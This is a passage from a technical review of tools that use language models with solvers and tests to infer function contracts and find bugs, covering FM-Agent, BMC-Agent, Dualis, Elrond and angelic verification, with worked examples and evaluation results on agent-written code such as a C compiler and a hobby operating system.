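With the contracts in place, FM-Agent checks every function separately and in parallel. It assumes that the callees will meet the function's expectations, as in any compositional proof. FM-Agent works forwards from the precondition, whereas Hoare's assignment rule works backwards. The model writes in English what must hold after each piece of code, until it reaches a return. It then judges whether the condition it wrote for that point implies the contract's postcondition.

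For the faulty path through from_keyword, the steps are as follows.

| Point in the code | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|
| Start | s is not empty |
| After the first assignment | "first" is the first character of s |
| After the test on "first" | That character is not one of the 16 |
| After "return None" | The result is None, and s starts with none of the 16 |

The caller-derived contract allows None only if s is not a keyword. The last row would satisfy this contract if every keyword began with one of the 16 characters. "nullptr" doesn't, so the implication fails and FM-Agent flags the return statement as a possible bug. Under the body-derived contract, the same row describes what the function should do.

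Hoare's rule for branches requires both arms to reach the same postcondition. FM-Agent relaxes this slightly by letting each arm end with its own condition and joining the two with "or". The rule remains sound because each arm's condition implies the joint one.

The usual way to reason about a loop is to find an invariant and derive the postcondition from it. FM-Agent has the model propose the postcondition first and then look for an invariant that supports it. In the division program from earlier, the model might propose that x = r + y·q and r < y after the loop, which the invariant x = r + y·q supports. If the model had also proposed q ≥ 1, which is false for 3 divided by 5, no invariant would work, and FM-Agent would then have the model propose another postcondition. Ding and colleagues chose this order because they found that models have more trouble with invariants, which must stay true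 through every pass, than with postconditions, which must be true only when the loop ends.

Going through a large program one statement at a time would take a huge number of model calls, so FM-Agent groups statements into blocks. Ding and colleagues defend this with a small experiment in which Claude Code correctly predicted the results of benchmark functions in 438 of 444 cases. In a newer release, the default minimum block is 40 lines. CCC has about 29 lines of code per function, so many of its functions would each be a single block. The model would then carry out the Hoare-style steps within its own reasoning, where nothing checks them individually.

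Some English conditions are precise enough for a solver, and FM-Agent can have the model translate those into formulas. "The remainder is smaller than y" becomes r < y. "The string s is a reserved keyword" might become keyword(s), where the solver has no definition for "keyword". Ding and colleagues treat such undefined names as a sign that the English was too vague, so FM-Agent ignores any formula that contains one and falls back on the model's judgment. This is a neat test for vagueness, but it can't catch a translation that is precise and wrong.

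### Confirming a suspected bug

A model can make a mistake at any of these steps, so FM-Agent also tries to trigger every suspected bug in the running program. It has the model write an input for the whole system instead of calling the suspect function directly. For from_keyword, which lies at the end of a chain of calls that starts at the compiler's entry function and passes through seven functions, the model produced this C program:

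```
int main() {
    int* ptr_a = nullptr;
    return 0;
}
```

Developers can understand such a test without knowing the compiler's internals. It also protects against false alarms like the one about storebuffer, because an input given to the compiler as a whole can only lead to arguments that real callers pass. Ding and colleagues checked whether a model can write such tests by explaining ten CCC bugs to one, and its tests triggered all ten.

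Crashes are easy to recognise, but to detect wrong output, FM-Agent compares the result with that of a reference program, such as the established compiler GCC or the database DuckDB. Where no reference exists, it compares the result with the generated contracts. This check is weaker because a wrong contract could lead FM-Agent to confirm a bug that isn't there.

In the evaluation, FM-Agent tried up to ten times to trigger each suspected bug. If all ten attempts failed, it marked the bug as unconfirmed and did not report it as genuine. This removes many false alarms, but it must also remove some real bugs that are hard to trigger. According to the tool's documentation, its bug reports show the required postcondition next to the actual one, along with the responsible lines of code, the triggering input and the raw test output.

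A full run is expensive, so FM-Agent has an incremental mode for programs that change. In this mode, it uses the developer's goal, taken from a prompt or from the note that accompanies a code change, to find functions whose contracts may need updating. It rechecks a function if its code is new or modified, if its contract has changed, or if it calls a function whose contract has changed. Checking only the modified functions would miss those that a coding agent should have changed but didn't.

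### The evaluation on four agent-written systems

Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on four systems that coding agents had written. Together, the systems have 277,000 lines of code and 8,549 functions. The analysis took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, and it found 522 new bugs.

| System | What it is | Earlier testing | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | Unit and integration tests | 339 |
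| VibeTensor | Deep learning framework | 208 C++ and 203 Python test cases, comparison with PyTorch, review by several agents | 141 |
| VibeOS | Operating system (kernel only) | Partial, with no details released | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | Database engines for fixed sets of queries | Comparison with DuckDB | 19 |

FM-Agent found about one bug for every 16 functions, using roughly 400,000 tokens per function and 6.5 million per bug. Since it reports only bugs that a test has triggered, the total should contain far fewer false alarms than a list of possible bugs that a model flagged without testing them. The total doesn't show how many bugs the tool missed.

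In CCC, 111 of the bugs led to incorrect code in the compiler's intermediate language, 68 made compiled programs produce the wrong output, 39 involved missing or incorrect error messages, and 14 made the compiler crash or hang. A version of the tool that used only the function bodies and skipped the Hoare-style reasoning found 57 bugs, so it would have missed most of the 339.

These bugs had survived a lot of testing. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote the compiler over two weeks for just under $20,000. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The project page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, lists large programs that pass their own tests when compiled with CCC, including the database PostgreSQL, which passes all 237 of its regression tests. The page also warns that "None of it has been validated for correctness". Established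 projects like these rarely use a keyword as recent as "nullptr", which may be why testing missed the fault in from_keyword.

Still, random testing easily found some of CCC's bugs. Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers on random programs, ran one of these tools on CCC in March 2026. It quickly exposed wrong translations, and he had OpenAI's agent Codex fix 11 bugs. After that, about 400,000 random programs from two tools revealed no more. The fixes were made in his own copy of the compiler, so FM-Agent may have found some of the same bugs in Anthropic's version. By finding 339 bugs, FM-Agent improved on the tests that the developers had run, but its advantage over the best tests available may be smaller.

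Regehr did expect more bugs that his tools couldn't find. Error messages are a likely place for them, because random testing with valid programs can't show that a compiler accepts invalid ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) had already reported that CCC fails to flag many errors, such as arithmetic on a whole record of data. The 39 faulty or missing messages that FM-Agent found fit this pattern.

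VibeTensor is probably a better example of code that no person understands in detail. Agents at NVIDIA built it in about two months, while people set the goals but did not review individual changes (Xu, Chen and colleagues, *VibeTensor*, 2026). The agents wrote the tests along with the code, typically adding one after finding a failure. Such tests are good at keeping old bugs from returning, but a misunderstanding that the agents never noticed can affect both the code and its tests. FM-Agent found 50 bugs that silently produced wrong results (such as incorrect values or data shapes), 51 cases of missing or incorrect error handling, and 19 memory problems.

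*Bespoke OLAP* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a separate database engine for each fixed set of queries. While an agent writes the code, the system repeatedly compares the engine's answers with DuckDB's. FM-Agent still found seven bugs that gave wrong query results, including one that cut off a number's extra digits instead of rounding it. I count these among the most convincing results because the earlier tests were designed to catch exactly this kind of error.

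The other 12 are three crashes and nine cases where the engine silently accepted invalid input. Those nine are harder to judge because Wehrstein and colleagues deliberately build each engine for particular queries and parameter ranges, and send other queries elsewhere. If the invalid inputs fall outside those ranges, the caller is at fault under Meyer's division of duties.

VibeOS had the least testing behind it. Its developer, kaansenol5, describes it in *VibeOS* as a hobby system and says that "some stuff is not even tested". Four of its 23 bugs corrupted memory or overflowed the stack, and two caused infinite loops. Another was in net_ping, a function that checks whether another computer responds. The function used whole-number division on the time limit to set the number of attempts, so a limit under 10 milliseconds produced zero attempts and an immediate failure. A caller that asks for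 a 5-millisecond wait expects at least one attempt, so caller expectations ought to reveal this sort of mistake.

### What the researchers do not claim

Ding and colleagues say that FM-Agent is not sound, so a function that passes its check may still be wrong. The model can write a contract that is too weak, or accept an implication that doesn't hold. The tests at the end make its bug reports more trustworthy, but they can't catch a wrongly approved function, because FM-Agent runs them only on functions it already suspects.

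Every step depends on the quality of the model. FM-Agent's documentation warns that weaker models may hallucinate and reach incorrect conclusions, and it recommends Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the larger Claude Opus models. The number of bugs found therefore depends partly on the one model used, which dates from early 2026, and a stronger model might well find more.

FM-Agent also handles only sequential code, so it reasons about each function as if nothing else were running. It can miss bugs that depend on timing, which are common in operating systems. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* describes a report that a function could use memory after another call had released it, but only if two calls ran at once on the same data. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the rest of the program allows simultaneous calls. Ding and colleagues suggest that FM-Agent could later adopt rely-guarantee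 reasoning for concurrent programs.

They present the tool as a complement to formal verifiers, which remain the better choice where a team needs a guarantee and has the resources to get one. Formal verification takes a lot of work. Several researchers spent about a year and a half on FSCQ, a verified file system for sequential use. Anvil is a framework for verifying controllers, the programs that manage computer clusters. One controller took around two and a half person-months, and the proofs were 4.5 to 7.4 times as long as the code.

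## The case for caller-derived contracts checked by a solver

FM-Agent leaves most of its verdicts to a language model. In *Agentic Model Checking* (May 2026, since revised), Sun, Liu and colleagues present BMC-Agent and say they want a solver to give the verdicts instead. They agree that callers are good evidence of what a function requires, but they accept a contract inferred by a model only after a solver or a run of the program has checked it.

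Language models reportedly often write small helper functions without safety checks, while every function that calls them happens to make those checks first. The contract therefore exists only in the callers, and a model can recover it by reading them. But a model cannot reliably show that no input leads to an error, because that takes exhaustive reasoning about arithmetic and memory.

### Searching every run up to a limit

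BMC-Agent relies on bounded model checking, in which a solver searches for a violation within a fixed number of execution steps. The checker first translates the code into a logical formula. Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write the search, slightly simplified here, as

E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

where τ is a run of the program, E(τ) means that the code can run this way, and P(τ) means that the run has the desired property. If the solver finds such a τ, it is a counterexample, a concrete run with every value filled in. If there is none, the property holds for every run that the formula covers. Some properties, such as the ban on out-of-bounds reads, are built in, so the checkers can find bugs before anyone has written a contract.

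Loops are the main reason for the limit. The checker replaces a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The division program from earlier needs three passes to divide 17 by 5, so a bound of two would miss a bug that appears only on the third pass. The checker can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy, which fails if the loop could still continue. *CBMC* (2023), which describes a widely used checker for C, gives the example of a binary search for which six copies are enough and any lower bound makes the assertion fail. *Kani* (2026), which describes a similar checker for Rust, explains that when all the unwinding assertions pass, the copies cover every run, so the bound no longer weakens the result. BMC-Agent uses both checkers, one for C and the other for Rust.

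Contracts make the search much faster. Suppose a function contains a loop whose body must be copied N times, and the function is called K times. Copying the function in at each call puts N × K loop bodies into the formula. With a contract, the checker examines the loop once and then replaces each call with a stub that may return anything the contract allows. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that this cut the time from 42 seconds to 1.8 on a test program with N = 10 and K = 10.

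They also state that if the function's body passes its check at a given bound, using the stub will not make the checker miss a violation in a caller that it would have found at the same bound by copying the body in. The stub can still cause false alarms if the contract is too weak, as we saw with divide.

### A function that reads four bytes

Sun and colleagues explain their method with read_u32, a function adapted from VibeOS, the hobby operating system that FM-Agent also analysed. They wrote a small parser around it for packets, which are blocks of bytes sent over a network. Here buf is the address where the packet begins, and len is its length in bytes.

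```
read_u32(p):
    return the number stored in p[0], p[1], p[2], p[3]

parse_packet(buf, len):
    if len < 8 or read_u32(buf) ≠ MAGIC: return 0
    return decode_header(buf, len)

decode_header(buf, len):
    if len < 8: return 0
    count := read_u32(buf + 4)
    if 8 + 4·count > len: return 0
    sum := 0
    for i from 0 to count - 1:
        sum := sum + read_u32(buf + 8 + 4·i)
    return sum
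```

The function read_u32 doesn't check that there are four bytes to read. In the example, the model first proposes the precondition that p is not null. The solver checks read_u32 by itself under this precondition and finds a counterexample in which p points to fewer than four readable bytes. If there are only three, for instance, p[3] is past the end.

Whether this is a bug in the program depends on whether any caller can pass such a p. There are three calls to consider.

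| Call | Bytes it reads | Why they are inside the packet |
|---|---|---|
| read_u32(buf) | 0 to 3 | len is at least 8 |
| read_u32(buf + 4) | 4 to 7 | len is at least 8 |
| read_u32(buf + 8 + 4·i) | 8 + 4i to 11 + 4i | i is at most count − 1, so the last byte is at most 7 + 4·count, which is below len |

None of the callers can produce the counterexample, as long as buf holds len bytes, so BMC-Agent doesn't report a crash. Instead, the model proposes a stronger precondition, valid_range(p, 0, 4), which means the four bytes starting at p are readable. The precondition has to follow from what the callers can pass. The solver then checks read_u32 again, and the function passes.

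After that, BMC-Agent can use the contract in place of the function. When it checks decode_header, it replaces each call to read_u32 with a stub and must establish that four bytes are readable at that call. A postcondition that let the stub return any 32-bit number would be enough, because decode_header compares count with len before using count.

That comparison also shows why one might want a solver. The original code computes 8 + 4·count with 64-bit numbers. If the programmer had used 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 4,294,967,295, a packet could declare a count of 1,073,741,824. Four times that is one more than the largest 32-bit number, so it would become 0, and the test would compare 8 with len. An eight-byte packet would pass, and the first read inside the loop would be out of bounds. A person or a model could easily miss this mistake, but a solver that represents every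 bit would find it on the first pass through the loop.

In the from_keyword example, the callers helped establish what the function should return. Here, the precondition of read_u32 is apparent from its body, which reads four bytes, and the callers are needed to decide whether they or the function should be responsible for handling a short buffer. That decision covers only calls from inside the codebase, although outside code could call these functions too.

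### How the first contract comes about

The model's first draft of a contract can be better than "p is not null". The VibeOS function net_get_mac copies a six-byte network address into a buffer, and in the first version of the paper, the model's first draft already required the buffer to have six valid bytes.

The model drafts each contract from the function's body and a limited number of the calls to it. It gives priority to conditions that the calls support, in case the body contains a bug. If the body and the calls seem inconsistent, the model records the conflict, and it can look up more calls, callees or data structures before revising the draft.

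These contracts have to fit a small formal language of comparisons, logical connectives and predicates like valid_range, because the solver can't check English. In practice, a clause that mixed in some prose could end up as a comment in the generated code, and the function would pass even though nothing had checked that clause. The first version of the paper describes a setting that prevents this by forcing contracts into purely formal expressions.

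BMC-Agent also drafts a callee's contract before its callers' contracts, the reverse of FM-Agent's order. When the model reads a call, it has the caller's code but not yet its contract, so it has to guess what the caller is meant to achieve. As with NLForge, this matters less for memory safety.

A second agent configures the check by choosing how many times to unroll each loop, which optional checks to turn on (such as one for numeric overflow) and which callees to include in full. Turning on every check for every function would make the real violations hard to find among irrelevant warnings. Including a callee in full makes sense when it is small and a stub would return too wide a range of values.

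### Is the counterexample real?

Sun and colleagues found that, for large programs, much of the difficulty comes after the solver finishes. A counterexample may depend on inputs that the rest of the program never supplies, as the bug report about storebuffer did. BMC-Agent groups similar counterexamples and puts a representative of each group through four stages.

The first stage replaces the stubs with the real bodies of the callees, fixes the inputs to the values in the counterexample and runs the solver again. If the violation disappears, it depended on a result that no real callee returns.

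The solver then checks whether callers can supply those inputs. It takes one caller at a time and searches for a run in which that caller passes them, then moves up to that function's own callers. Because it checks each step separately, it can find that every step is possible even when no single run can take them all. For example, one step might need a packet longer than 100 bytes, and the next a packet shorter than 50.

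In the third stage, a model writes a test program that starts from the highest caller it can use, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it. A crash is strong but not conclusive evidence of a bug, because the test itself may be at fault. The first version of the paper gives the example of calloc, a function that reserves memory for a number of items of a given size. VibeOS's calloc multiplies the two numbers without checking whether the product is too large. BMC-Agent was right that this is a bug, and someone had independently reported it. But the solver's counterexample asked for 2⁶³ items of size zero, which is zero bytes, so there was no overflow. The test crashed because it then treated this empty block as an array of 2⁶³ elements, so the crash didn't demonstrate the bug in calloc.

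The last stage is a realism audit. Fixed rules reject counterexamples that fit some known patterns, such as those involving pointers that a driver framework always sets up before the function runs. A language model assesses the rest. In the first version's run on VibeOS, 145 counterexamples remained after grouping. The audit classed 85 as unrealistic and 26 as uncertain, and the researchers counted the remaining 34 as findings.

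This is a weak point in "agents propose, solvers verify", since a model's opinion decided whether most of those reports counted. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how risky such decisions are by comparing several ways of filtering false alarms out of 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, the filters discarded 11 to 18 of the 40 real bugs. Their tool, EVIDENT, has the model prepare the code for analysis but leaves the verdict to a conventional program analyser. It removed 49% to 64% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and no real bugs. BMC-Agent's audit is based on more evidence than a bare warning, because a solver has already produced a concrete run, but I still expect a few real bugs among the 111 discarded reports.

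### When a stronger precondition hides a bug

After a counterexample is rejected, as with read_u32, the model proposes a refinement, which is either a stronger precondition for the function or a stronger postcondition for one of its callees. This is the most delicate step in the method because the solver assumes the precondition holds and ignores every input it rules out. Any function will pass if its precondition is strong enough, the extreme case being a precondition that no input satisfies.

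People make this mistake too. Kolyakov and colleagues examined 2,005 bounded checks from 24 open-source projects, most of them apparently written without AI, and found errors in the stated properties or assumptions of 35. One check in a Rust library was meant to cover the case where the code doesn't stop with an error. To select that case, it required the condition "the address differs from A or differs from B" to be false. Since A and B are different, the condition is always true, so the check covered no inputs. It still passed, as did all the other checks with this kind of error or either of two others, 21 in total.

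An assumption can also look reasonable while excluding the inputs that trigger a bug. Li and colleagues describe an audio driver that rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value to limit a loop over a 16-slot array. A model could plausibly assume that the value lies between 0 and 16. But the driver receives it as a 64-bit number, which may be negative, and then stores it in 32 bits. The number −4,294,967,279 passes the test, becomes 17 when the driver shortens it, and sends the loop past the end of the array. Under the assumed range, the analyser correctly proves that this error can't happen, so it doesn't report the bug. A manual review and an earlier filter based on a language model had both missed it.

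Sun and colleagues therefore define when a refinement is admissible, and a guard tests each proposal before BMC-Agent adopts it. The most important condition here is that the refinement be justified, which for a stronger precondition means that it must follow from the inputs the observed callers can actually supply. Suppose parse_packet accepted any packet of at least two bytes. A two-byte packet would reach read_u32(buf), which would read out of bounds. Requiring four readable bytes would make read_u32 pass when checked alone, but parse_packet doesn't guarantee four bytes, so the guard should reject the requirement. The model then gets the reason for the rejection and may try again. After a limited number of attempts, BMC-Agent records the counterexample as unresolved.

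A second safeguard is that every caller must establish the stronger precondition. If parse_packet can't guarantee four bytes, its own check should fail at the call. This works only if nobody strengthens parse_packet's precondition in the same unjustified way.

The guard also has gaps. It can consider only the callers that BMC-Agent has observed. It also does not check non-deletion, one of the conditions in the definition, so a refinement that passes the guard may still not be admissible. Passing therefore does not prove that nothing has been hidden.

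### What it found

BMC-Agent succeeded on 18 of 29 Linux driver targets, while the same solver without the agents succeeded on 10. The agents therefore add a good deal, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reading callers, because the agents also choose the checks, the bounds and the callees to include. The researchers proposed 42 fixes to Linux, and the maintainers have merged 14. I give the merged fixes more weight than the raw bug counts because people who know the code agreed to change it. The tool also found 68 defects in eleven other projects. Sun and colleagues estimate the cost at about $0.15 per function, or roughly $750 for a program with 5,000 functions.

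According to the first version of the paper, 16 of the 34 findings in VibeOS were in stb_truetype, a third-party font library, so they provide little evidence about code written by agents. In Claude's C Compiler, the tool reported 25 bugs, 24 of which were possible crashes in helper functions that no current caller misuses.

The remaining error was in align_up, which rounds a number up to a multiple of another. When asked to round the largest number that the machine can represent up to a multiple of 8, it returns the number unchanged, although that number is 7 more than a multiple of 8. Nothing crashes, so the built-in checks don't detect the error. The solver found it only because the model had written a postcondition requiring the result to be a multiple of the second number.

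One bug in 25 was of this sort, for which a contract is most needed. The model was also less reliable at stating what a function should compute when the code was complicated. In the compiler's routines for extended-precision numbers, the contracts described a different byte layout from the code's, which caused four false alarms that the realism audit later removed. The solver can show that the code and the contract disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

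### What "verified clean" means

If the solver finds no counterexample, BMC-Agent records the function as verified clean. This means the selected properties hold within the chosen bounds for inputs that satisfy the inferred precondition, with some callees replaced by stubs. If a check succeeds without testing any conditions, the tool marks the result inconclusive.

Each qualification can matter. VibeOS has a function, vfs_lookup, that splits a file path into parts and stores them in a 32-slot array without checking that they fit. A path with 33 parts overflows the array. With a bound of four passes, the default in the first version, the solver would never reach the overflow. It could at most report that the loop might continue past the fourth pass.

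A contract whose postcondition is too weak can hide bugs in the function itself, because BMC-Agent checks the function against the same contract it uses when checking the caller. It can't hide bugs in the caller. If the contract of align_up had required only that the result be at least as large as the input, the faulty function would have passed verification. In the first version, Sun and colleagues call this the main way the tool misses bugs, and say the tool can't detect it by itself because a permissive contract produces no counterexample to investigate.

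The best indication of how much such checks miss comes from checks that people wrote carefully by hand. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) reports an experiment with 73 checks of individual functions in four embedded operating systems. The experiment covered only memory safety, which can be checked without specifying what a function is for. The checks detected 74% of the known defects that the researchers had put back into the code, and larger bounds revealed another 9%, leaving about one in six undetected.

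## The case for contracts that only need to prove the caller

A function that always returned 6 satisfied the contract we derived for f, although the developer wanted x² + 6. A tool that looks for bugs in f needs a stricter contract, but someone who only wants to show that the calling program works may not. A contract is adequate for this purpose if it is strong enough to prove the caller correct and the function satisfies it, even if it leaves out other things the developer wanted from the function.

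Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts*, apply this standard to small client programs that call large libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A client of 20 lines may rely on a hash table of 3,000. Automatic tools can often prove things about the client but not about the library, so the researchers prove the first and test the second. They look for contracts for the library functions such that:

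- a solver can prove the client's assertions if it assumes the contracts, and
- a test generator with a fixed budget cannot find a run of the library that breaks a contract.

An assertion is a condition, written into the program, that must hold whenever execution reaches it.

### A set of non-negative numbers

Their main example is a client that puts integers into a set, takes them out again and adds them up.

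```
S := new set
repeat any number of times:
    v := any integer
    if v ≥ 0: insert(S, v)
sum := 0
while not empty(S):
    sum := sum + remove(S)
assert sum ≥ 0
```

The contracts can describe the set only through observers, functions that report on it without changing it. Here the observers are empty, size and min, which returns the smallest number in the set. This keeps the library's internal data structures out of the proof. The researchers' tool, Dualis, finds these contracts:

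| Function | Contract |
|---|---|
| new set | S is empty afterwards |
| insert(S, v) | If v ≥ 0, and S was empty or had min(S) ≥ 0, then min(S) ≥ 0 afterwards |
| empty(S) | The result is true exactly when S is empty, and the call doesn't change that |
| remove(S) | If S was not empty and min(S) ≥ 0, then the result is at least 0, and afterwards S is empty or min(S) ≥ 0 |

The set S starts empty and the client inserts only non-negative numbers, so throughout the first loop S is empty or has a minimum of at least 0. In the second loop, each removal returns a number that is at least 0 and preserves this condition, so the sum never drops below 0.

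These four contracts leave out most of what a set should do. A library that stored 0 in place of every number it received would satisfy them all, and the client's assertion would still hold.

### Learning from failed proofs and failed tests

Dualis searches for the contracts and the client's loop invariants together. A learner proposes both, and a solver checks whether they prove the client. If they don't, the solver returns a counterexample and the learner tries again. Once the proof succeeds, the test generator runs the library functions on many inputs and checks the contracts each time. If a test fails, the generator returns the observed behaviour to the learner, whose contracts must allow it from then on. The search ends when the same contracts pass both the proof and the tests.

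Failed proofs tend to make the contracts stronger, and failed tests make them weaker. Suppose the learner proposes that `remove` always returns 0. This is enough to prove the client correct, but a test that inserts 4 and removes it will refute the contract. A learner that patched the contract to "0 or 4" would then need "0, 4 or 9", and would never finish. The learners in Dualis therefore favour short, general formulas, such as "the result is at least 0". A test that inserts −3 would refute that too, which pushes the learner towards a condition on min(S).

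One of the learners is a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompt contains the client, the library functions' names and argument types, the conditions to prove and any counterexamples found so far, but not the library's code. The model can still guess a lot from the names, for example that a container is not empty just after an insertion. Wrong guesses do little harm because the solver and the tests check each one.

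When a test fails, Dualis always changes the contract and never treats the failure as a bug in the library. If remove sometimes returned the wrong non-negative number, the contracts would allow it and the client would pass. If the bug could make the sum negative and the tests revealed this, no adequate contracts would exist, and Dualis would search until it ran out of time. This makes the method better suited to proving programs correct than to finding bugs.

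Zhou and colleagues combined proofs and tests in a similar way in 2021. Their tool, Elrond, works on OCaml programs and doesn't need the source code of the libraries they call. Random tests show which behaviours the contracts must allow. Failed proofs show combinations of behaviour that at least one contract must forbid. A learner then looks for formulas that separate the two.

However, the tests can miss ordinary behaviour. In one example, the client joins two stacks by pushing items from one onto the other. Elrond's first contract for push ruled out pushing a number that was already on the stack, because no test had done so. In a second phase, Elrond uses the solver to find behaviours that a contract forbids but that would not break the client, and loosens the contract to allow them. The loosened contract for push allows pushing 1 onto a stack that already holds 1 and 2. The goal is a maximal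 set of contracts, as in the work of Albarghouthi and colleagues.

Elrond found adequate contracts for all 22 correct clients in its evaluation, in under three minutes each, and produced failing inputs for five incorrect clients. Loosening the contracts took longer, and only 16 of the 22 clients reached maximal contracts within an hour. The researchers then used the proof assistant Coq to try to prove that the real library functions satisfied the inferred contracts. They succeeded for 64 of 68, including three that had been too strong before loosening. The other four came from runs that had reached the time limit. This is good evidence that contracts inferred from a client can also be true of the library. But Elrond's users had to supply invariants for recursive clients, whereas Dualis finds them itself.

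### Contracts that hold in one program

Suppose the set library had no min function. Then no contract that uses only empty and size could both prove the client correct and hold for every use of the library, because empty and size can't be used to tell whether the set contains a negative number. But this client never inserts one, so whenever it calls remove on a nonempty set, the result is at least 0.

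Uppar and colleagues call this a contextual contract. It belongs to one call in one program and has to hold only for the arguments and library states that the program produces at that call. Dualis tests it by running the whole client on different inputs and checking the contract each time execution reaches the call.

Contextual contracts make the proof much simpler. An ordinary contract may need a precondition, and the solver must then show that every call meets it. This is why the earlier proof had to track min(S) through both loops. A contextual contract has no written precondition, since the client's behaviour determines which calls the contract must cover. In the example, insert needs no contract, and the only fact the proof must carry through the second loop is sum ≥ 0.

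But the contract may be false in other programs. For example, a program that inserts −3 and then calls remove will get −3 back. Even a small change to the original client can make its contextual contracts false, so Dualis would have to test them again. We also can't merge the contextual contracts of several callers case by case, because that requires a written precondition for each caller.

### Results on 43 clients

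The evaluation used 43 C++ clients, most of which the researchers adapted from unit tests. Twenty-eight use data structures from Facebook's Folly or Google's Abseil library, one uses Android code, and 14 come from a verification competition. SeaHorn, an established automatic verifier, could prove only seven of the clients. In the table, a general contract is one that must hold for any caller.

| Learner | Solved with general contracts | Solved with contextual contracts |
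|---|---|---|
| Solver that doesn't generalise | 10 | 15 |
| Decision trees | 19 | 21 |
| Decision trees using formulas from the language model | 25 | 28 |
| Language model | 38 | 41 |

The language model did best by a wide margin, and it usually needed far fewer attempts. On one benchmark, the decision-tree learner took 12 minutes, with 311 proposals and eight rounds of testing. The model took about three minutes, with three proposals and two rounds. It could also write any formula the task required, while the decision trees could compare at most two variables at a time. Every learner failed on one client because the client's assertion was about the last item in a list, and the library had no observer for that item.

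Uppar and colleagues judged all the learned contracts to be valid. They checked the first set by hand. When they repeated the language model runs, they used a solver to check whether the new contracts followed from the ones they had already checked, and they read any that didn't. Another 30 minutes of testing after each run found no violations. The tests alone would be weaker evidence, because the generator kept an average of 34 distinct test cases per contract, and these exercised about half of the possible branches.

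These results are impressive, but the libraries made the task easier. Folly and Abseil are mature, so there were correct contracts to find, and a language model's training data probably included many hash tables and linked lists. That training would help much less with a helper function that a coding agent wrote for one program.

### Wrong programs that pass

The library's side is only tested, so a client can pass even though the program is wrong. To show what the proof adds to testing the whole program, Uppar and colleagues use a function foo with a hidden counter that starts at 0. If the argument equals the counter, foo returns 2 and raises the counter by 3. Otherwise it returns 0. The client calls foo any number of times with arbitrary arguments, adds up the results and asserts that the total is never 1,220.

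The assertion is false, but showing this with a test would take 610 correct guesses of the counter. Dualis needs only one test in which foo returns 2. The contract must then allow that result, and no contract that allows it can prove the assertion. The proof covers every way of combining the observed behaviours, even if each behaviour appeared only once in the tests.

The researchers also planted bugs in 15 of their clients, making two buggy versions of each. An operation that could break the assertion ran only after one particular value had come up 100 times in a row. Testing missed the bug in all 30 programs. With general contracts and the language model as learner, Dualis didn't verify any of them, but with contextual contracts it wrongly verified 11.

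In the set example, suppose the client inserts a negative number only after such a rare event. Tests of the client never reach the event, so the false contextual contract "remove returns at least 0" isn't ruled out, and the proof succeeds. Testing would rule out the same claim as a general contract, because the test generator can insert a negative number into a set directly. Adding a precondition that the set contains only non-negative numbers wouldn't make the proof succeed either, since the solver would find that the client can violate that precondition.

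The researchers say these bugs are not very realistic. All 30 are in the clients, which the solver examines in full, so we can't infer from the result of 0 out of 30 how often a rare bug in the library would escape the tests and leave a false contract in place.

For smaller functions, a model checker can replace the tests. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check whether a change to a function affects its callers. In its example, a function called shrink should reduce both dimensions of a box by 2. The old version reduces only the width, and the new version fixes this. The only caller reads just the width. A language model proposes the contract "the new width is the old width minus 2", which doesn't constrain the height, and the model checker proves that the old version satisfies it. It then compares the new version's width with the contract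 and finds no difference. Comparing the whole box would have flagged the fix as a problem.

This method produced contracts that passed its checks for 36 to 40 of 51 small C programs, depending on the language model. The researchers then had the models try to strengthen the contracts beyond what the callers needed. Where they could compare the results, most contracts had not become any stricter (18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 for the three models). Charalambous and colleagues conclude that stopping at what the caller needs "costs almost nothing". That may be true of these programs, which average about 20 lines, but the comparison shows only that the models found little to add, not how close the contracts came to fully describing the functions. The method also treats the old version as the standard, so a wrong width that was already there would count as correct.

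### Giving missing code the benefit of the doubt

Sometimes there is no library code to test, because it belongs to another company or hasn't been written yet. An ordinary verifier then assumes the missing code could do anything. If a missing function returns a pointer, for example, the verifier treats the pointer as possibly null and every use of it as a possible crash. *Angelic Verification* (Das, Lahiri and colleagues, 2015) instead describes a tool that warns about an assertion only if it can't find an acceptable specification of the unknown code and inputs that would make the assertion hold.

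An acceptable specification has to be short, and it has to be permissive, which means that it must not rule out behaviour the programmer evidently expected. Consider this function:

```
bar(x):
    if x is not null: g := 1
    else: g := 2
    write 5 to address x
```

The write is safe only if x is never null. But then the "else" line could never run, and the programmer presumably wrote it for a reason. The assumption that x is never null is therefore not permissive, so the tool reports a bug. If bar did not test x for null, the tool would make that assumption and report nothing.

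Angelic verification's permissive assumptions can hide real bugs. One driver routine releases a lock twice, acquires it once and then asserts that the lock's depth is above 0. The tool can satisfy the assertion by assuming that the depth starts at 2 or more. In the real system it starts at 0, so the assertion fails. Angelic verification has nothing to test its assumptions against, whereas Dualis would have tested its assumptions about a library.

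Das and colleagues tried the tool on 18 combinations of a Windows driver and a rule, 13 of which contained a known bug. A verifier that assumed the worst raised 25 false alarms. The angelic version raised none but missed four bugs. It found all 13 once the researchers added a simple model of driver startup, which sets values like the initial lock depth. On ten other Windows modules, it used no models of the surrounding system but still matched 80% of the null-pointer reports from PREfix, a Microsoft tool that has carefully built ones.

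Microsoft later built the technique into its Static Driver Verifier. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues (2020) report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that it found 112 true bugs across almost a thousand drivers and suppressed tens of thousands of spurious reports. They describe the aim as finding more bugs, not showing that none remain.

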